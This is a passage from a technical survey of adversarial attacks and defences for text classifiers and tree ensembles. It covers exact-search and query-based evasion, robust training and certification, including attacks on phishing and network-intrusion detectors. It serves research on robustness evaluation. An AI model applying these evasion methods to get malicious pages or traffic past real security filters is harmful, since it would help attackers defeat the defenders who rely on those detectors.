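| Embeddings, PGD | 92.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% |
| Embeddings, FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% |
| TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% |
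| TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

The weak results in embedding space may arise because the perturbations stop short of the next word. In the three-word example, a classifier can resist every change within 0.3 of "fine" and still fail on "good". But Hou and colleagues removed the usual limit on perturbation size, so a tight limit can't be the whole explanation. The steps may also have been too few, or have led in directions where no real words lie.

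Training on real word swaps worked better but lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, whereas training on HotFlip's character swaps had slightly improved it. Word swaps change a text's meaning more often than character swaps do, so some of the training examples probably carried the wrong label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found that adversarial training against word swaps made a classifier slightly easier to fool with character edits, raising the attack success rate by 3.3 points.

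More computation helps both the attacker and the defender. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam filters of many sizes on adversarial examples found by a gradient-guided token search. Larger filters needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation. At every size, if the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation, the attack succeeded more often. This advantage shrank as the filters grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough filters could take more computation to attack than to defend.

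## Boosted trees attacked by exact search

A tree ensemble's score stays constant until the input crosses a threshold, so the attacker has no usable gradient. The attacker can still change the input gradually, which isn't possible with text, even though text models provide a usable gradient. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) instead read the thresholds from the model and computed the smallest change that flips its decision. Of all the models they tested, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool.

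### How an ensemble computes its score

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. With two labels, it returns one if the sum is positive and the other if negative. A random forest trains its trees independently, whereas boosting adds them one by one, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost is a popular program for boosting.

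The gradient in gradient boosting is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ensemble's score, which the trainer uses to decide how the next tree should change that score. It doesn't help an attacker, who needs the gradient with respect to the input, which is zero within each flat region.

Consider three stumps, which are trees that ask only one question:

```
A = −1    if x1 < 0.50,   otherwise +1
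B = −1    if x1 < 0.52,   otherwise +1
C = +0.5  if x2 < 0.30,   otherwise −0.5
```

The input (0.48, 0.60) scores −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5. Raising x1 by 0.01 does not change the score, so an attacker who estimates the slope with a step of that size gets zero. Raising it by 0.02 crosses A's threshold and lifts the score to −0.5. Raising it by 0.04 also crosses B's threshold, which lifts the score to +1.5 and flips the decision.

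The three thresholds divide the input space into six boxes, each with a constant score:

| x1 | x2 | Score | Smallest L∞ change that reaches the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0.30 or more | −2.5 | 0 (starting point) |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.30 or more | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.52 or more | 0.30 or more | +1.5 | 0.04 |
| Below 0.50 | Below 0.30 | −1.5 | Just over 0.30 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | Below 0.30 | +0.5 | Just over 0.30 |
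| 0.52 or more | Below 0.30 | +2.5 | Just over 0.30 |

Three boxes have a positive score, and the nearest is 0.04 away, so the minimal perturbation is exactly 0.04. The attacker only had to compare six boxes, although the space contains infinitely many inputs.

Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this remains easy for any number of stumps under an L∞ limit. Each feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so an attacker can find the worst case for each feature separately and add up the results. To find each worst case, the attacker sorts the thresholds within reach and checks the flat pieces between them. With ε = 0.03 in the example, x1 can reach 0.51, where A and B add up to 0, and C stays at −0.5. The score can't rise above −0.5, which proves that no change of up to 0.03 flips the decision.

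### Why deeper trees are hard to search

A deeper tree tests several features on the way to one leaf, so the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others, and the attacker can no longer treat them separately. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with the opposite label is then NP-complete, even with no limit on its distance from the original.

Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "u is true, or v is false, or w is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true when it is above 0.5. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. In the tree for the example clause, only the path where u is false, v is true and w is false violates the clause.

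If there are 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of each violating path gets the value −13, and every other leaf gets +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores 13, while an input that violates any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

This means no fast method can work on every possible ensemble, unless P = NP. But ensembles trained on real data may still be easy to attack, because they seldom encode hard logic problems.

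### Finding the exact minimum

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For the three stumps, let a, b and c be 1 when x1 < 0.50, x1 < 0.52 and x2 < 0.30, respectively. The programme is then:

```
minimise     the distance from x to the box described by a, b and c
subject to   a ≤ b
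             1.5 − 2a − 2b + c ≥ 0
```

The first constraint is there because any number below 0.50 is also below 0.52. The expression in the second constraint is the ensemble's score, which must change sign. Deeper trees need an additional variable for each leaf, and constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree and make it agree with the answers on its path. The method works for the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms because the answers determine how far each feature has to move.

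A solver fixes some of the answers and calculates how small the change could be if the remaining variables could take fractional values. If that is larger than a change it has already found, it discards every combination with those fixed answers. This can take exponential time, but when the solver finishes, no change smaller than the best one it found exists.

### The discretised gradient

Exact search is too slow to generate millions of training examples, so Kantchelian and colleagues also developed an approximate attack, called a discretised gradient in the first version of their paper and symbolic prediction in the published one. The attack measures how much the score changes when one feature moves by a step large enough to cross thresholds. In the stump example, steps of 0.02 and 0.04 on x1 raise the score by 2 and 4. Both give a slope of 100, although the true derivative is zero.

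Testing every pixel of an MNIST digit this way would normally take 784 runs of the ensemble. But a tree's output can change only if the altered pixel appears in a question on the image's path through the tree. In a tree of depth 4, that path has at most four questions. With 1,000 trees, the attacker therefore needs at most 4,000 tree evaluations instead of 784,000.

The attacker changes the pixel that helps most, then repeats. This usually produced a good adversarial example in less than a second, while exact search took up to several hours on some of the hardened models described below.

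### Did trees really come last?

Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST. The boosted model had 1,000 XGBoost trees with a maximum depth of 4. They compared it with a random forest, two linear classifiers, a neural network with three small hidden layers, a maxout model and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which compares the input with stored training examples. They attacked 100 test images that all the models had classified correctly.

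The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool in all four norms, although their accuracy was competitive. An attacker had to change a median of only 8 pixels to fool the boosted model. The Gaussian-kernel machine was the hardest to fool.

The attacks were not equally strong, however. In most norms, the solver found the smallest change that made the trees misclassify an input, but the attacks on the neural network and the kernel machine used only gradient descent, which may miss smaller changes. In the first version of the paper, the solver ran out of time on every L2 attack on the trees. More time could only have reduced the distances it found, so those results may overstate the trees' robustness.

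The maxout model is a fairer comparison because the solver found exact minimal perturbations for it too. Its L0 median was about twice that of the boosted trees. On this task, the trees therefore rank below the maxout and linear models. It is less certain that they rank below the neural network, or that the kernel machine ranks first, because a stronger attack might have found smaller changes for the network or the kernel machine.

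Still, a better attack on the network would probably not have shown the trees to be more robust. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) reports exact results for an ordinary XGBoost model trained on all ten digits, with an average minimal perturbation of 0.043 in L2 norm. The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found for their small MNIST network have an L2 norm of about 1.6. The two experiments used different images and the network's figure is only an upper limit, but an attacker would have to shorten those perturbations to about a fortieth of their length to match the figure for the trees.

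### Thresholds in the wrong place

The trees' weakness on MNIST comes largely from where training puts the thresholds. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.01 separates black pixels from white ones, but an attacker can cross it by brightening a black pixel by 0.01. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of an ordinary boosted model for 2s and 6s and found that many were close to 0 or 1.

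An attacker can cross many of these thresholds at once, and the jumps add up across the trees. Goodfellow and colleagues had described a similar accumulation in nearly linear networks. Boosted trees are extremely nonlinear, but Kantchelian and colleagues point out that they were even easier to fool. Small effects can evidently add up when the score is nonlinear and has no slope.

Ordinary boosted trees are very fragile on MNIST, but they can be much harder to fool on other data. For features scaled between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues list average minimal L∞ perturbations ranging from 0.0008 for a collection of spam web pages to 0.222 for breast-cancer records.

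### Retraining against a few changed pixels

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden the boosted model by training it on adversarial examples. In the first version of the paper, they altered up to 10 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, retrained on the original and altered images together, and repeated this 60 times. The median number of pixels an attacker had to change rose from 8 to 30, and the model made fewer test errors. But smaller changes, as measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, were now enough to fool it.

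The published version adds adversarial examples while the ensemble is growing. Before each of 1,000 new trees, the trainer alters up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the trees built so far, producing more than 11 million altered images. The model again became more robust in L0 and less robust in the other norms. Exact search on this model was still running after a day, so its L0 result is an upper bound.

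Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the side effect occurs because boosting never revises earlier trees, so the fragile ones from the first rounds stay in the model. This can't fully explain the side effect, because it also appeared in the first version of the experiment, which rebuilt the whole ensemble each time.

The choice of norm probably matters more. Training on images with a few heavily altered pixels tends to make the model rely on more pixels, but doesn't necessarily move its thresholds away from 0 and 1. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly can then cross even more thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein also added adversarial examples during boosting, but used L∞ perturbations. At ε = 0.3, this cut the error rate on 2s and 6s under the strongest possible L∞ attack from 89.6% to 15.1%.

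### Choosing splits that survive an attack

Chen and colleagues changed how each tree grows instead of adding adversarial examples to the training data. Ordinary training tries many combinations of feature and threshold at each node, scores each by how well it separates the labels, and keeps the best. The robust version scores each split by the worst result an attacker could produce by moving every training example by up to ε.

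They illustrate the difference between ordinary and robust trees with ten points. One split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every answer wrong. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right under any allowed perturbation. An ordinary tree uses the first split, and a robust tree uses the second.

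Only examples within ε of the threshold, which Chen and colleagues call the ambiguity set, can change sides. An attacker can distribute 50 such examples between the two sides in 2^50 ways, far too many to check for every possible split. For boosted trees, the training program therefore considers only four cases: all the examples in the set stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. It uses the lowest of the four scores to rate the split.

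With 200 trees and a training budget of ε = 0.3, this raised the average L∞ distortion needed to fool the MNIST model from 0.072 to 0.373, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 98.0%. These distances come from a query attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. Chen and colleagues also ran exact search on the model that separates 2s from 6s. The exact-search figures below for all ten digits come from Zhang and colleagues, who used other samples of images to test models trained in the same way.

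| Average L∞ perturbation | Query attack | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 versus 6, ordinary trees | 0.168 | 0.064 |
| 2 versus 6, robust trees | 0.406 | 0.315 |
| Ten digits, ordinary trees | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| Ten digits, robust trees | 0.373 | 0.270 |

The query attack made every model look more robust than it was, particularly the ordinary ones, so it understated how much robust training had helped. On ten digits, robust training made the required perturbation about 19 times as large when measured with exact search, but only five times as large when measured with the query attack.

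Robust splits helped less on other datasets. On cod-rna, a set of measurements of RNA sequences, the minimal perturbation rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%. MNIST is unusually suited to robust splits because most of its pixels are near 0 or 1, which leaves a wide gap in which to place the thresholds.

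### A faster white-box attack

Exact search took Zhang and colleagues about six minutes per image on the ordinary ten-digit model. They developed an attack that takes about a quarter of a second and still uses the trees' structure. They describe an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same leaf tuple get the same score.

The attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, usually far from the original. It then searches the leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree. Among those that still give a wrong label, it moves to the one closest to the original input, and it repeats this step until none is closer than the current one.

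The search can cross a flat region in one move, and it computes each new score by replacing one leaf value in the sum. It also considers only trees whose thresholds currently keep the input from moving closer to the original. On an MNIST model with 400 trees, this left about 368 neighbouring tuples to check at each step. Checking them takes roughly as much computation as running the model once.

The search can get stuck far from the nearest adversarial example, as the stump example shows. Suppose it starts in the box where x1 is between 0.50 and 0.52 and x2 is below 0.30, which has a score of +0.5. Changing A's leaf or C's leaf makes the score negative again, and changing B's leaf doesn't bring the input closer to the original. So the search stops at a distance of just over 0.30, although the nearest adversarial example is only 0.04 away. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues start from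 20 random points and add random jumps when the search gets stuck.

| Attack on ordinary ten-digit trees | Average L∞ perturbation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SignOPT, which sees only labels | 0.195 | 3.7 seconds |
| Cube, which makes random changes and sees scores | 0.056 | 4.4 seconds |
| Leaf tuples | 0.029 | 0.24 seconds |
| Exact search | 0.014 | 375 seconds |

The leaf-tuple attack still overestimated the minimal perturbation for this model by a factor of two. It came much closer on the robust version, where it found 0.290 and the exact value was 0.270. On HIGGS, both methods found an average perturbation of 0.004, but exact search took 52 minutes per example and the leaf-tuple attack took 0.036 seconds.

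### From attacks to guarantees

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. To guarantee robustness, a defender needs a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. A programme that computes the exact minimum provides both, so the method that Kantchelian and colleagues designed for attacks can also certify a model.

Faster certificates use the fact that each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box containing all the inputs that reach it. For a single tree, the defender measures the distance from x to every box with a different label and takes the shortest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

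An input to an ensemble selects one leaf from each tree, so the boxes of those leaves must all share some region. If every pair of boxes overlaps, then all of them share a common region. The defender can therefore draw a graph that links overlapping leaves. Each possible output corresponds to a set of leaves, one per tree, that are all linked to each other. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the graph only has to cover the neighbourhood of the input being checked, but it can still contain too many such sets to examine.

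A simpler method adds up the values of the worst reachable leaf in each tree, whether or not the leaves' boxes overlap. If this total doesn't flip the decision, the input is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the example has a fourth stump, which gives +1 if x1 is below 0.46 and −1 otherwise. The starting score becomes −3.5. With ε = 0.03, the attacker can raise x1 above 0.50 or lower it below 0.46, and either move raises the score to −1.5. The simple method adds both increases and gets +0.5, so it can't certify the input, although it is safe. Chen and colleagues reduce this error by merging small groups of trees and discarding combinations of leaves that don't overlap. Merging A with the fourth stump would correct the error in this example.

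On ordinary ten-digit MNIST trees, the certified distance averaged 0.011, the same as the exact minimum to three decimal places. Computing it took 5 seconds per image, compared with 367 for the exact minimum. On the robust version, the certified distance was 0.253 and the exact minimum was 0.264. The match was looser on other data. For the spam web pages, the ordinary model's certified distance was only about two thirds of the minimum.

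### Training with the certificate

Andriushchenko and Hein used the tree-by-tree method in training, choosing each new tree to reduce the method's upper bound on the loss under attack. At ε = 0.3, their ensemble misclassified 3.8% of 2s and 6s under the strongest possible attack, compared with 6.9% for the robust splits of Chen and colleagues. Almost all its thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a fully black or white pixel by 0.3 can't move it across them.

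They also compared the certified accuracy of their trees with that of the best certified convolutional networks at the time. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Boosted trees | Best convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), ε = 0.1 | 76.8% | 69.3% |
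| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.3% | 32.0% |

The trees did surprisingly well for models that test individual pixels, but they classified only 41.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Trees are better suited to tables of measurements, where each feature has a consistent meaning.

Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks, but trees are easier to certify because adding up the worst leaf of each tree often gives nearly the right answer. On all three image datasets in the table, the error rate that the certificates guaranteed for the trees matched the error rate under attack. In a deep network, each layer acts on the output of the one before, so errors in the estimated range can grow from layer to layer.

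### Trees designed for verification

Another approach makes certification easier by restricting the thresholds. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the perturbation budget apart. An attacker can then use each feature against at most one tree. In the stump example, the thresholds of A and B are only 0.02 apart, so the ensemble meets this condition only for budgets below 0.01.

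That study covered ensembles whose trees vote for a label. Removing trees that broke the rule slightly lowered accuracy, but usually made the ensembles more robust and much faster to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosted trees, whose scores are summed. Under L∞, exact verification takes polynomial time, because an attacker can find the worst leaf of each tree separately.

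Under norms such as L1 and L2, the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted trees. All the changes now share one budget, so the attacker has to choose which trees to attack by weighing how much each could change the score against the distance required. Calzavara and colleagues provide an algorithm that is usually fast in practice. Their methods verified large-spread models up to 100 times faster than existing methods verified standard ones.

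### Robust tree training in 2025 and 2026

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares eight training methods on six datasets. It still uses the integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues for exact verification, so its accuracy figures under attack don't depend on the strength of a particular attack. The table gives median results for two of the larger datasets, with L∞ budgets of about 0.00015 for card fraud and 0.007 for malware.

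| Training method | Fraud: no attack | Fraud: worst case | Fraud: training time | Malware: no attack | Malware: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s | 58% | 41% |
| Ordinary boosting | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s | 56% | 45% |
| Forest with robust splits | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s | 60% | 57% |
| Groot forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s | 59% | 58% |
| Boosting with robust splits | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s | 59% | 46% |
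| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s | 60% | 60% |

Groot is a newer way of choosing robust splits that computes the best worst-case score exactly and quickly. Groot and Robust Boost, the method of Andriushchenko and Hein, gave the best overall robustness, but Robust Boost took about a thousand times as long to train on the fraud data. The robust splits of Chen and colleagues worked well in forests but poorly in boosted trees, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why.

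On the fraud data, the models lost little or no accuracy under attack, which is almost suspiciously good. The attack budget was tiny, so moving a few thresholds slightly may have been enough to resist it. A model that always gives the more common answer would also lose no accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models gained robustness this way on the fraud data, and accuracy alone can't rule out the same explanation for the other models.

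Verification is now often slower than training. Groot forests and forests with robust splits took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, and verification time rose steeply with the number and depth of the trees. This slows development, because a developer who tunes a model for robustness has to verify every candidate.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) extends verification beyond single inputs. It uses the finite set of boxes to measure how common robustness or fairness violations are across the whole input space, rather than only checking whether one exists.

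Some developers still harden trees by training them on adversarial examples from query attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) did this for an XGBoost phishing detector, adding examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set. It reports that the detector's robustness index rose to 0.755, level with an ordinary random forest, while accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The paper used Square Attack both to generate the added examples and to measure the index. Query attacks missed much smaller perturbations in the MNIST experiments, so exact search would better test how much the detector improved.

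## Tree-based security detectors attacked by queries

Exact search requires a copy of the model. Someone trying to get a phishing page past a company's filter usually has no copy and can only submit pages and see the results. Security detectors often use tree ensembles, so how well trees resist query-based attacks matters in practice.

Measured resistance depends heavily on the choice of attack. In a July 2026 test, an XGBoost phishing detector lost almost no accuracy to one query attack but most of its accuracy to another at the same budgets. The test used the Robustness Index, which Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) had introduced for neural networks in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*. Their July follow-up, which applied the index to random forests and XGBoost, is also the source of the retrained phishing detector mentioned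 at the end of the previous section.

The index is a model's accuracy under attack, averaged over a series of budgets up to ε = 0.3. Rajhans and Khawarey rescaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, so the largest budget lets an attacker move every feature by 0.3 standard deviations. If an attack has no effect, the index equals ordinary accuracy. The average doesn't show at which budgets a model fails. A detector with 98% accuracy at the smaller half of the budgets and 0% at the larger half gets an index of 0.49, the same as one with 49% accuracy throughout.

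### Three searches without a gradient

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the gradient from the model's scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed it as a black-box version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacker picks a feature at random, raises it slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses:

```
slope along feature i  ≈  [ loss(x_i raised by h) − loss(x_i lowered by h) ] / 2h
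```

The attacker uses two queries to estimate the slope for one feature, changes that feature in the direction indicated by the slope, then picks another. The original attack used a step size of h = 0.0001 to estimate each slope.

Square Attack doesn't estimate slopes at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by moving every pixel of an image to one end of its allowed range, in vertical stripes. The attacker then repeats three steps:

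1. Choose a random square of pixels and, for each colour, move the whole square to +ε or −ε.
2. Query the model and compare the correct label's score with the highest other score.
3. Keep the change if the correct label's lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.

The squares shrink during the search. They suit convolutional networks because the filters process small patches of the image. On a 50-layer ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, versus 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Tabular data has no neighbouring pixels, so squares lose this advantage, but the random search still works on any model that returns scores.

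*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduces an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. The attacker starts from any misclassified input and uses binary search along the line to the original input to find a misclassified point close to the decision boundary. The attacker then tries many small random steps from that point and checks which ones keep the wrong label. Averaging the steps, with a minus sign for those that restore the correct label, gives a direction pointing away from the boundary. The attacker moves in that direction and runs another binary search, which usually finds a misclassified point closer to the original.

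This also works on trees, although their scores are constant almost everywhere, because the probes start where the label changes. Most of a tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat pieces, each at a threshold of a single feature. Near such a piece, only that feature determines whether a random step changes the label, so the average points along that feature's axis.

### Scores on four datasets

The phishing dataset has 48 features describing web addresses and pages. The other three datasets contain network traffic, which the detectors had to classify as normal or as an attack.

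| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
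| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

By these figures, a tester who ran only ZOO would prefer XGBoost to the random forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, XGBoost did better on only one of them, UNSW-NB15, where both models failed badly. The forest's accuracy there fell almost to zero at budgets above 0.167. (Its ZOO figure on that dataset is uncertain, since Rajhans and Khawarey also give it as 0.949.)

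These results should lower confidence in the earlier finding that tree ensembles still detected about 99% of malicious traffic under a query attack that changed one feature at a time. The datasets differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a single query attack can miss most of a tree ensemble's weaknesses.

The follow-up also tests a small neural network on two of the datasets. On phishing data, its index fell from 0.857 without an attack to 0.610 under the fast gradient sign method. XGBoost fell further under Square Attack, while the random forest held up better. On UNSW-NB15, the network's index was 0.692 under the same gradient attack, far above that of either tree ensemble under Square Attack. These results don't suggest that trees gain much protection from lacking a gradient. They also don't allow a fair ranking of the models, because the follow-up didn't run Square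 Attack on the network.

The network's figures may also be too high. PGD did less damage to it than the one-step attack, which is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. The small step size would explain this more simply than the clipping that Rajhans and Khawarey blame, which keeps each step within the budget. Ten steps of 0.01 can't move a feature by more than 0.1, so PGD couldn't use the larger budgets. With steps of 0.1, PGD did more damage than the one-step attack on UNSW-NB15 (an index of 0.674 compared with 0.713).

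### Why ZOO finds nothing in a flat region

ZOO's two probes get different scores only if a threshold lies between them. Suppose an ensemble has 100 thresholds on a feature, spread evenly over four standard deviations. Probes 0.0001 standard deviations above and below the current value have about a 0.5% chance of straddling one. Otherwise, the scores are identical, so the estimated slope is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that feature. Probes 0.1 standard deviations above and below would straddle five on average.

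Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO fails on XGBoost because the model's surface is piecewise constant. To check whether they had given ZOO too few queries, they raised the share of features probed in each round from 12% to 100% and, separately, the number of steps from 20 to 200. On phishing data, XGBoost's index did not change.

These tests rule out a shortage of queries as the cause of the failure, at least within that range. But neither test varied the width of the probes, and a narrow probe in a flat region gives a slope of zero however often the attacker repeats it. The tests therefore don't show whether all slope estimates fail on trees or only those from narrow probes.

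Other evidence favours the second explanation:

- Random forests are piecewise constant too, yet ZOO cut the forest's index on HIKARI-2021 from 0.998 to 0.654. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that averaging makes a forest's surface smoother. The average of step functions is still a step function, but it can have more and smaller steps, so a probe is more likely to cross one.
- On UNSW-NB15, probing all the features instead of 12% of them lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852. Some probes or moves must have crossed thresholds there.
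- The discretised gradient of Kantchelian and colleagues works on boosted trees because its steps are wide enough to cross thresholds.
- Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, attacked XGBoost with NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed inputs. On a dataset for predicting income, it cut accuracy from 85.3% to 1.0%.

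One of the follow-up's own measurements also complicates the flat-region explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey used TreeSHAP, which divides an ensemble's output among the input features, to see how ZOO's changes affected the explanations given to security analysts. The explanations for XGBoost changed considerably while its labels stayed the same. TreeSHAP depends on the input only through which side of each tree's thresholds the features fall on, so ZOO must have moved some inputs across thresholds. The labels may have stayed the same because ZOO moved the inputs in the wrong directions.

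A more direct test would repeat the experiment with probe widths from 0.0001 up to the full budget. If wide probes brought ZOO's index close to Square Attack's, that would show that the narrow width caused the failure. Until someone runs this test, the data show only that ZOO with narrow probes fails on this model.

A high ZOO index is weak evidence of robustness. Retraining the phishing detector on Square Attack examples roughly doubled its index under Square Attack but lowered its index under ZOO from 0.977 to 0.928, so the retrained model would have looked weaker if ZOO had been the only test.

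### How reliable the other scores are

The gap between ZOO and Square Attack is consistent across random seeds. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five seeds, the average gap for XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

The gap between Square Attack and HopSkipJump is less certain. HopSkipJump ran on 120 samples, compared with 300 for the other attacks, so chance alone could shift an accuracy near 65% by eight or nine percentage points. It also used few queries, with 20 random steps in each of eight rounds, or 160 steps in total if that number stayed constant. The original version starts with 100 steps and takes more in each later round, or about 1,600 over eight rounds.

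HopSkipJump finds much smaller perturbations when it has more queries. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, its median L∞ perturbation fell from 0.023 after 1,000 queries to 0.005 after 20,000. Rajhans and Khawarey say that Square Attack is more efficient for the same number of queries when there are many features, but they didn't give the attacks equal numbers of queries. They also expect HopSkipJump to fall further behind Square Attack as the number of features grows, but their results only partly support this. For XGBoost, the gap was smallest on NF-ToN-IoT, which has the fewest features (10), but largest on UNSW-NB15, which has about half as many features as HIKARI-2021. For the random forest, the gap almost vanished on the phishing data, which have 48 features. Giving HopSkipJump too few random steps could also make the gap grow with the number of features, because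 it needs more steps to estimate a direction when there are more features.

Like the figures from the query attacks on the MNIST trees, Square Attack's figures are upper limits. Rajhans and Khawarey recommend Square Attack as the main test for tree ensembles, which makes sense for simulating an outsider who can see scores. But developers have access to their own trees, so they can use the stronger attacks that use the trees' thresholds.

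### Turning distance into something with a slope

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found another way to use labels alone. They consider how far the input has to move in a given direction before its label changes, rather than how the score changes with the input. The attacker can measure this distance with a binary search, and it usually changes gradually with the direction even when the model's output jumps.

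For example, suppose a tree changes its answer when feature 1 rises by 0.04, whatever the value of feature 2. An attacker who moves at an angle φ to the feature 1 axis reaches the boundary after a distance of

```
0.04 / cos φ
```

The distance to the decision boundary is 0.08 at 60°, 0.057 at 45° and 0.04 at 0°. The tree's score has no usable slope, but this distance does, and the attacker can follow it down towards the shortest route. With many features, Cheng and colleagues tilt the current direction slightly in 20 random ways, measure how each tilt changes the distance, and average the results to choose the next direction.

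They tested the attack on boosted trees trained with LightGBM, another popular boosting program, and on a convolutional network:

| Target | Queries | Average L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| Trees, HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| Trees, MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| Trees, MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| Trees, MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |
| Network, MNIST | 22,940 | 1.188 |
| Network, MNIST | 126,486 | 1.011 |

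On MNIST, the attack found smaller perturbations for the trees than for the network, and used fewer queries. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which uses the gradient, needed an average perturbation of 0.992 on the same network, which is still larger than the average for the trees.

The distance of 0.55 for the MNIST trees is probably well above the true minimum, even though it hardly improved after 12,000 queries. Exact search found an average of 0.043 for an XGBoost model trained on the same digits, and a thirteenfold gap is hard to explain by differences between the models alone. The search can settle on a poor direction because the distance jumps when a small change in direction makes the attacker miss one region with the wrong label and hit another further away. Cheng and colleagues' convergence proof requires a smooth boundary, which trees don't have.

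### Giving the trees a slope

An attacker with a copy of the trees can smooth them and then use ordinary gradients. Castiglione and colleagues replace each yes-or-no question with a sigmoid, so that an input goes partly down both branches. For a threshold v on feature j, the share that takes the "above" branch is

```
σ( (x_j − v) / (τ · s_j) )
```

where s_j is the feature's standard deviation and τ is a temperature that sets how gradual the change is. Multiplying the shares along each path gives the weight of its leaf, and the ensemble's output becomes a weighted sum that software can differentiate.

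The temperature matters a great deal. Take a stump that returns −1 below 0.50 and +1 above it, with an input of 0.48:

| Width of the sigmoid (τ · s_j) | Smoothed output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1.00 | 0.000004 |
| 0.02 | −0.46 | 20 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.5 |

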